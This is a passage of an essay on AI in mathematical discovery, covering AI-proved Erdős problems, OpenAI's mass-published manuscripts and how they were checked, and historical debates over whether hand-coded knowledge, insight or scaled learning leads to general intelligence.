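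Some researchers have looked for insight in the reasoning that models write out as they solve a problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that an early version of its reasoning model had stopped mid-solution to reconsider, and that its output called this an "aha moment". D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such changes of direction help, using more than a million samples of written reasoning from models at many stages of training. The changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved the answer. Making a model reconsider when it was very uncertain did improve its accuracy, but the words "wait" or "aha" are poor evidence that a model has restructured the problem. The researchers studied open models that they could examine during training, and the stronger models behind the new theorems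 may behave differently.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies announce their successes but seldom say how many problems their models failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean without human help.

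A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. These results may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument but reach the spending limit before finishing the required translation into Lean. Astra's attempts cost nearly twice as much as planned because OpenAI hadn't published its prices when the test began. When Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards, they excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

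They then made further attempts with Astra, with varied settings and larger budgets, and it solved five problems in all:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, all failed. On a first look, the ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 contain six distinct arguments, so at least these two problems were not solved by a single lucky find.

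Astra's proof for Problem 548 shows how simple such a proof can be. Erdős and Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, where a tree is a connected graph without cycles. The proof goes through every possible order of the points and counts the edges at the first point in each. For a graph with *m* edges, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each edge has two ends and each end comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders. The main step is to prove by induction that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if the graph is missing some tree with *k* points. Dividing both by (*n* − 1)! gives 2*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*, so such a graph has at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges.

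Checking this argument takes far less work than finding it. The hard part was to think of counting over orderings, and with that idea the argument fits in a paragraph. This is close to insight in Yudkowsky's sense, since one abstract idea replaces examining graphs case by case.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Most are general proofs, which a program like AlphaEvolve could not have found by searching for an object with a high score.

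About 42 per cent of the results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. In the first corrections, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch, cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Outside checking has been slow and uneven. One of the most important claims is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for mistranslation, and an outsider has rerun the check. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems computers can't solve even approximately, also has a Lean certificate. But Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*,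 the day after the release, that apparently no human had yet understood that proof or almost any of the others.

Results without Lean proofs need more caution. Liu ran OSVerify, a program in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them, on 11 of the manuscripts and found mistakes in every one. A mistake can be anything from a slip to a gap that ruins the theorem, so a manuscript with a mistake may still have a correct result. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

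*What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines the originality of 38 groups of results. It finds new constructions, established theorems applied in unfamiliar settings, and adaptations whose earlier sources deserved more credit. The unit distance proof has a similar mixture, but these judgements are provisional because the study did not independently check many of the main proofs.

More claims followed before people had caught up with the earlier ones. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also announced a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics, which a committee of five physicists is keeping private until they are convinced it is correct. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. According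 to Liu, Alpöge released a short note and a Lean proof that is reportedly 17 million lines long. If this proof holds, it makes OpenAI's result about 7/8 obsolete after six weeks.

### Disputes over whose ideas they were

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that the model had only found solutions in papers he had missed. Many of the later results, by contrast, answer questions that nobody had answered in print. It is harder to tell how much the models took from work that was nearly finished.

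Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Navier–Stokes proof caused a more serious dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

### Research without a proof checker

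Lean can confirm that a proof is right, but no program can do this for a paper about machine learning experiments. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested The AI Scientist, a system that writes a whole paper of this kind, from the idea to the references. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance, a modest result given that the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. As Yamada and colleagues point out, the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, but at a greater cost and among many others, and somebody would still have had to find them.

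### What outsiders can test

Most of these results came from closed models, so outsiders can remove only the tools around a model, such as a library or harness. Adamczewski's earlier benchmark, OEIS Open, used conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Neither access to an offline library of mathematics papers nor an elaborate harness changed the models' accuracy on it. The models may already have learned the literature they needed, or they may have been unable to use the library effectively. To test the learned prior itself, someone would have to retrain a model without, for example, the papers on towers of number fields, and then give it the unit distance problem. Only a company with the training data and enough computing power could do this.

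Transfer is easier to test, at least on released models, and the results are impressive within mathematics. DENDRAL's designers had to rebuild their planner to extend it from ketones to amines, while a reasoning model can take a new problem in ordinary mathematical language. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results. Outsiders can't check this on an unreleased model, and according to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

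Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and programs had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Astra, with 172 failed attempts, had run out of problems it could solve at that budget, but a different model had not. A proper test of whether a model has run out would keep that model fixed and raise the budget until it stopped finding anything. Outsiders could try this on a released model while the company keeps it available, but not on the model that wrote the manuscripts. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, which would at least show where its successes stop.

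The human contribution is the hardest to measure. People at OpenAI may have chosen the 4,000 problems, but some mathematicians suspect that the model proposed many of them itself, because they are so specialised. The company didn't answer when journalists asked. For the unit distance proof, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with the help of OpenAI's coding agent. But the proof relies on theorems that people had already proved, and the length of its Lean versions gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version that assumes two earlier results and needs only 14,831 lines, little more than 1 per cent as many. Different programs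 wrote the two versions, so the line counts are not strictly comparable.

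## Can knowledge engineering lead to general intelligence? Five theories

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether writing knowledge into a machine can make it generally intelligent, meaning able to handle nearly any problem a person can. Lenat thought it could, because he believed machines mainly lacked knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks they lacked insight, which a list of facts doesn't supply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts can't fully state what they know. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, came to doubt that logic accounts for enough of thinking. Richard Sutton expects systems that learn with more computation to eventually outperform whatever people code by hand. These theories overlap, and someone could consistently hold several of them.

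### Machines lack content

Lenat's argument has four premises:

1. A program, like a person, learns new things by relating them to what it already knows.
2. Existing programs know very little, so they learn slowly.
3. A better design can't make up for missing knowledge.
4. People can state enough of the missing knowledge to get a program started.

It follows that people should write knowledge down until a program can learn the rest by itself. Lenat and Ramanathan Guha, a leading member of the Cyc project, defended the third premise in 1993. They wrote that researchers can make only limited progress by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation (AIR) before somebody has to supply the content.

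In the same reply, they called Cyc an engineering effort, not an experiment whose sole purpose was to test a hypothesis. This is hard to reconcile with the 1987 paper by Lenat and Feigenbaum, which listed the need to test ideas experimentally on large problems among the three major findings of AI. An engineering project can be useful even if its premises are false, so Cyc's paying customers are not evidence for the four premises.

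The most serious objection is that language models start from random weights and learn a great deal without anyone coding facts for them. Lenat's defenders could reply that these models need far more text than any person reads, and that a program that already had many facts might need less. That is possible, but nobody has shown it with Cyc's facts. Among the discovery programs, DENDRAL supports the third premise within one speciality, but AM, which got stuck on remainders, fits the theory less well than Lenat thought.

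### Hanson's defence of Cyc

Robin Hanson took Lenat's side in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The argument about Cyc began when Yudkowsky remarked in passing that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had made it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of why Cyc was the right next step, and that Yudkowsky ought to explain what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky answered with the titles of five of his essays.

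On 1 December Hanson replied with a post called "I Heart Cyc". He took three main points from the essays: that AI researchers had wasted time on messy logics when methods based on probability worked better, that it is better to generate specific knowledge from general principles than to be told a lot of it, and that there is much hidden machinery behind the words people use. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this. He summarised the lesson of EURISKO as "architecture is overrated", and added that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take Lenat's own conclusion seriously.

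Hanson knew the usual complaints about Cyc, such as its logic-like language and its secrecy, but thought any project of that size would attract them. He admitted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. But he predicted that if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations, since no other source came close to its size, scope and integration.

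Cyc mattered to them because of a larger disagreement about how quickly an AI could advance. Yudkowsky expected that an AI might improve its own design and pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. If accumulated content matters more than design, such a leap is less likely, because an AI can't acquire facts about the world just by redesigning itself.

Yudkowsky replied that nearly everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. But Cyc's rule that parents love their children might become "if G17 holds between two things, so does G42", and nothing in the rule would connect G42 with love. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc might really understand the word "four", and perhaps some other simple mathematical objects,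 but nothing about the real world.

Hanson answered that the test was unfair, because a person whose every word became a random symbol could not hold a conversation either. Yudkowsky then argued that a trainer can get a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson pointed out that computers already do many things no chimpanzee can learn. He wrote that "surely we just don't know" whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best weak ability to develop first.

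The renaming test is less decisive than Yudkowsky suggested. If somebody renames everything consistently, Cyc can still derive the same conclusions in the new symbols, just as Deep Blue still finds the same moves. But a move can be played on a board, whereas a conclusion about G42 is useless without a dictionary. Language models also show that arbitrary symbols are no obstacle in themselves. A model receives each token as a number, and shuffling the numbers before training would make no difference to what it learned. Cyc's problem was probably that its symbols had too few connections to each other and to anything outside them.

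Under the post, a commenter asked sarcastically whether an AI would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Hanson expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary human writing. He got the order wrong, since language models learned from ordinary writing without relying on Cyc. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might still have too little content, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky said that each passing year had falsified Cyc's promise a little more.

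### Machines lack insight

Yudkowsky's own theory is based on insights, his term for items of knowledge that make a wide range of problems much easier to solve. His example is calculus, which does this for many problems in physics. He describes insights as knowledge about the structure of the search space. Someone who has an insight can also regenerate particular facts instead of storing them. On this view, EURISKO searched without insights. Cyc stored facts without the principles that produce them, so adding more facts would not have made it intelligent.

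Yudkowsky thinks Cyc is like a table of sums. In *Artificial Addition* (2007), one of the five essays, he imagines people who don't understand arithmetic and build calculators by storing sums one at a time. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries. A child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length. If somebody deletes 437 + 285 = 722 from the table, the machine can't recover it, but the child can do the sum again.

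The analogy suits his argument because arithmetic has a short rule that generates all its facts. Common sense may not have one. No general principle yields the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Even Cyc's builders preferred one general rule to many specific ones where they could find one, as with the rule about occupations that rarely overlap.

Hanson made a related objection in a 2010 post about New York. Land there is extremely valuable because of how people have organised the city, but nobody deeply understands why it works so well. He didn't expect anyone to find a theory that would let a new city suddenly surpass all the others, because a city works well mostly by getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, and that useful insights come in all sizes, with many small and few large. Yudkowsky, by contrast, guessed that about ten deep insights might separate the AI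 of the time from human-level AI.

Yudkowsky could appeal to chimpanzees again. Their brains share much of the gross structure of ours, yet they can't do science and people can, so a fairly small difference in design can matter enormously. Hanson attributed human power to the knowledge that language let people accumulate over generations. Both may be right, since a species would need brains capable of language before it could accumulate knowledge this way. But the comparison doesn't show that the difference in design consists of a few principles that we could discover and write down.

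Insights in Yudkowsky's sense certainly exist, at least for single problems. Counting over every order of the points, for example, reduced the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture to a paragraph. EURISKO is weaker evidence for his theory than he supposed. Its edits to heuristics began to work when Lenat divided the code into small slots, so at least one of its failures came from representation. The theory is also hard to test, because people usually recognise an insight only after it has solved something. Unless someone can identify the missing insight beforehand, saying that a program lacked one adds little to saying that its search failed.

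### Expertise that nobody can fully state

Dreyfus (1965) attacked the whole programme of written knowledge before DENDRAL's first results. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people process information in three ways that digital programs leave out. People take in much of a situation at the edge of awareness, without examining each item in turn, which he called fringe consciousness. They also distinguish the essential from the accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity, letting the context settle what something means.

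Dreyfus argued that nobody could write rules for this. A program must pick out the relevant facts from a potentially endless supply, so it needs a rule for relevance. It then needs another rule for when to apply the first, and so on. Context can't stop the regress, because a program has to work out the context from the same facts whose meaning depends on it. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought that programs could succeed in only two. Progress in the others, he said, would have to wait for a completely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only known prototype.

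He supported this with the field's record, which he thought showed early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 a program by Simon and two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation without getting a program that translated well. Dreyfus also noted that the Logic Theorist, a program by the same three researchers, had used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems in logic, while Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in under five minutes without using heuristics.

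Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He said that Dreyfus got most of his facts wrong and that a beginner could write some of the programs Dreyfus called impossible. His most important objection was that Dreyfus thought no algorithm could work because he couldn't imagine how one would. There was already some support for this objection from chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to one called MacHack.

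Dreyfus could answer that MacHack did not play as people do, and he went on to develop his own account of human expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but experts gradually stop needing them, so an engineer who interviews an expert gets back the rules of a beginner. PUFF's 55 rules reproduced most of a specialist's diagnoses, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. AlphaZero supports a weaker version, because it acquired judgement that nobody had stated, and some of its concepts have no names. But it did so on ordinary digital hardware, so Dreyfus was wrong if he meant that such judgement needs a new kind of machine.

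The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith applied related ideas directly to Cyc in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. dblp's listing for *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 47* (1991) shows his reply immediately after the journal version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. Smith complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to the details of a program, with almost no theory of what it is for a program to know something. He thought that a representation's meaning depends on its context and use, and that a system understands it partly by taking part in the world it describes. For example, someone can memorize a railway timetable, but to catch a train she must also know what time it is and where she is, and then get to the platform.

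John McCarthy, the leading advocate of logic in AI, gave a conciliatory answer in *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990). He suggested that logic could treat context as one more parameter, with *holds*(*s*, *c*) meaning that sentence *s* holds in context *c*. Cyc's builders were working on something similar. He asked Smith or his allies for the simplest problem they could find that needed their approach. One of McCarthy's own puzzles had been useful to Cyc in this way. In it, a program that knows that Napoleon died in 1821 and Wellington in 1852 should work out that only Wellington could have heard of the other's death.

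McCarthy's offer was fair and would have made the dispute more concrete, but it favoured his side. Whoever puts a puzzle into words has already chosen its objects, names and relevant facts, and Smith thought that choice was much of the difficulty. Critics of BACON made the same complaint about its tidy tables. A better test would be to have a system actually catch a train.

### Logic covers too little of thinking

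McDermott's criticism hurt more because he had worked on logic himself. McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, starts from Patrick Hayes's *Naive Physics Manifesto*, which proposed in 1978 that researchers make an all-out effort to write common sense in first-order logic. The case for such a project, which McDermott calls logicist, goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligent programs must rest on a large amount of knowledge.
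2. Researchers can write this knowledge down before deciding how a program will use it.
3. They need a notation with an exact meaning, and logic provides one.
4. A large part of thinking is deduction, so researchers can check what they have written by seeing what follows from it.

McDermott rejects the last premise. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion, but the conclusions of ordinary thinking are seldom guaranteed. Someone who infers how a soda cup came to be empty is choosing among possible explanations. Planning a trip doesn't prove that the plan will work, since the car may break down. If most thinking is like this, facts written in logic don't determine what a program should conclude, and researchers have to write the program to find out.

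McDermott also considered several defences of logic and found them inadequate. One was non-monotonic logic, which lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. He and Steve Hanks had found a story that such logics handled wrongly. Fred is alive and a gun is loaded. Somebody waits a while, then shoots Fred. The program assumes that things stay as they are unless something changes them, so it should conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But the logic equally allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, for no stated reason, so that Fred lives. Each version contains one exception to the assumption, so the logic provides no basis for preferring the sensible one.

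McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that his group had already produced two new formalisms that solved the problem by giving earlier events suitable priority. He accepted that finding the cause of the empty cup takes more than deduction, but held that deduction is essential to it. Similarly, a planner does something much like proving that a plan will work within a simplified model, and uses other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits the world. McCarthy thought people would go on using logic because it was "the only game in town". He bet that anyone who devised another general way to express common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

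In another reply, *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) thought McDermott didn't go far enough in describing logic's problems, and compared him to a child who has the evidence against Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe it. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, called McDermott's analysis somewhat superficial and rejected even the premise that programs must be based on a lot of knowledge.

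*Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1987) is the most useful reply to McDermott. Doyle agreed that most reasoning isn't deductive, because reasoning is an activity and a reasoner has to choose what to infer. He considered most valid deductions a waste of time, and noted that two reasoners with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose" depending on what they want. But he thought McDermott was too pessimistic about writing knowledge down. In his view, researchers can still describe a program's knowledge before building the program, provided they include preferences and plans as well as facts.

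Cyc later provided strong evidence for McDermott and Doyle's view, since its builders switched off the general theorem prover and relied on specialised reasoners. Deduction has been far more valuable for checking ideas. The Lean proofs of 2026 are entirely deductive, although language models found many of them by non-deductive means. In that limited sense McCarthy was right to bet on logic, because researchers who had given up on using it to produce ideas went back to it to test them.

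### Learning overtakes what people code

Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, based his theory on the history of AI. His short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* says that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods that used more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. He considers the contents of minds endlessly complex, so he recommends building in only methods for discovering that complexity, not what people have already discovered.

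The argument depends on how long researchers are willing to wait. Suppose hand-coded rules give a game program a lead of 300 rating points, and each doubling of computation adds 60 points to a rival program that learns. The lead disappears after five doublings, or ten years if computing power doubles every two years. If the rules also make the program harder to scale up, it falls behind sooner. But someone who needs a working program next year should still write the rules.

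Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, answered within days in *A Better Lesson*. He was himself sceptical of hand-coded facts, and had argued in *Intelligence without Representation* that robots could manage without an internal description of the world. But he objected that successful learning systems also depend on human ingenuity. People designed vision networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, so the networks did not have to learn this. People also collect and label the data. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all the resources a solution uses, including energy, and he warned that computing power might not keep getting cheaper as fast as before.

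AlphaGo Zero supports both Sutton and Brooks. It beat a program that had started from human games, as Sutton would predict, but it owed even more to human improvements in the design of its network. Sutton could reply that these were improvements to a general method, not knowledge of Go. The distinction is reasonable, but it narrows his lesson to the claim that people should put their ingenuity into methods that scale, which Brooks need not deny.

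In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning, argued that early AI had concentrated too much on knowledge people can state, and that the field had since swung too far toward tacit knowledge. He saw little sense in making a program relearn from data what people could simply tell it. He added that people need to give machines instructions and understand the machines' reasons, which is hard if a machine can take in knowledge only as training examples.

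Two of the cases support him. Nobody could fix KataGo's weakness by telling it the trick that beat it, but AlphaEvolve can take advice in plain language, and experts' advice almost always improved its results. The advice helps because the system has learned to read and use explicit knowledge, which is different from having that knowledge built into its design. Kambhampati's warning is therefore compatible with the part of Sutton's lesson that has held up best.

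### Whose view do language models support?

Lenat was right that an intelligent program must know a great deal, but he was wrong to think it would need a large hand-built stock of knowledge before it could learn much by reading. Language models know a great deal, and nobody coded that knowledge by hand.

Hanson predicted that if knowledge matters as much as Lenat thought, builders of serious AI would import Cyc. Knowledge did turn out to matter, but they didn't import Cyc. Hanson was wrong that no other source of knowledge came near it. Ordinary writing was already a far larger one, but using it required a program that could learn from text without people translating it first. His broader view has held up much better, because it covered everything that people accumulate in their culture, most of which was never in Cyc.

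Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would not lead to much, but he also misjudged the alternative. He put far more weight on clever algorithms than on computing power, and in 2008 he thought that a mind of roughly human ability might run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996. Modern systems need vastly more computing power than that to train. Hanson had just defended hand-coding, but in material he and Yudkowsky added in 2011, he credited recent successes to hardware that had become cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which is close to the lesson Sutton drew eight years later.

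When AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, Yudkowsky cited it as evidence for his view because it played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Language models were then evidence for Hanson's view on this point, because the most general systems depend heavily on what people have written. Yudkowsky later argued that they also support his own view, because a fairly simple design worked across many fields, where he believed Hanson had expected separate training for each. This is evidence against the view that general ability requires a mass of special machinery, but it is hard to find a clear prediction of it from either man in 2008.

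The insight theory is hard to score for another reason. A model that adds numbers it has never seen together must have learned something more general than a list of sums. It may therefore have acquired some of the general principles Yudkowsky wanted from an enormous number of particular cases. If so, he was right that stored facts aren't enough, and Lenat was right that a program needs to take in a huge amount of content before it can do much.

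Dreyfus would probably think that the way the models store knowledge fits his view. Training turned knowledge that people had written in sentences into weights that nobody can read. An engineer who wants to extract a rule from such a model faces much the same problem Buchanan did when he tried to get rules from the chemists.

Sutton isn't sure that language models fit his lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they clearly use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expected them to reach the limits of the available text, and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. That would be another example of the bitter lesson, with language models as the method that relied on human knowledge and lost. He also complained that a model learns to imitate what people say instead of predicting what will happen,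 and has no goal that would make one answer better than another. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had made a similar case for learning from experience earlier that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

The complaint about goals applies less to reasoning models, which train on problems where a computer can check the answer. Their success supports Sutton's preference for experience, but they begin with human text. For Sutton's prediction to come true outside games, someone would have to find a way to train a model from scratch in fields where, unlike in Go, random attempts almost never succeed.
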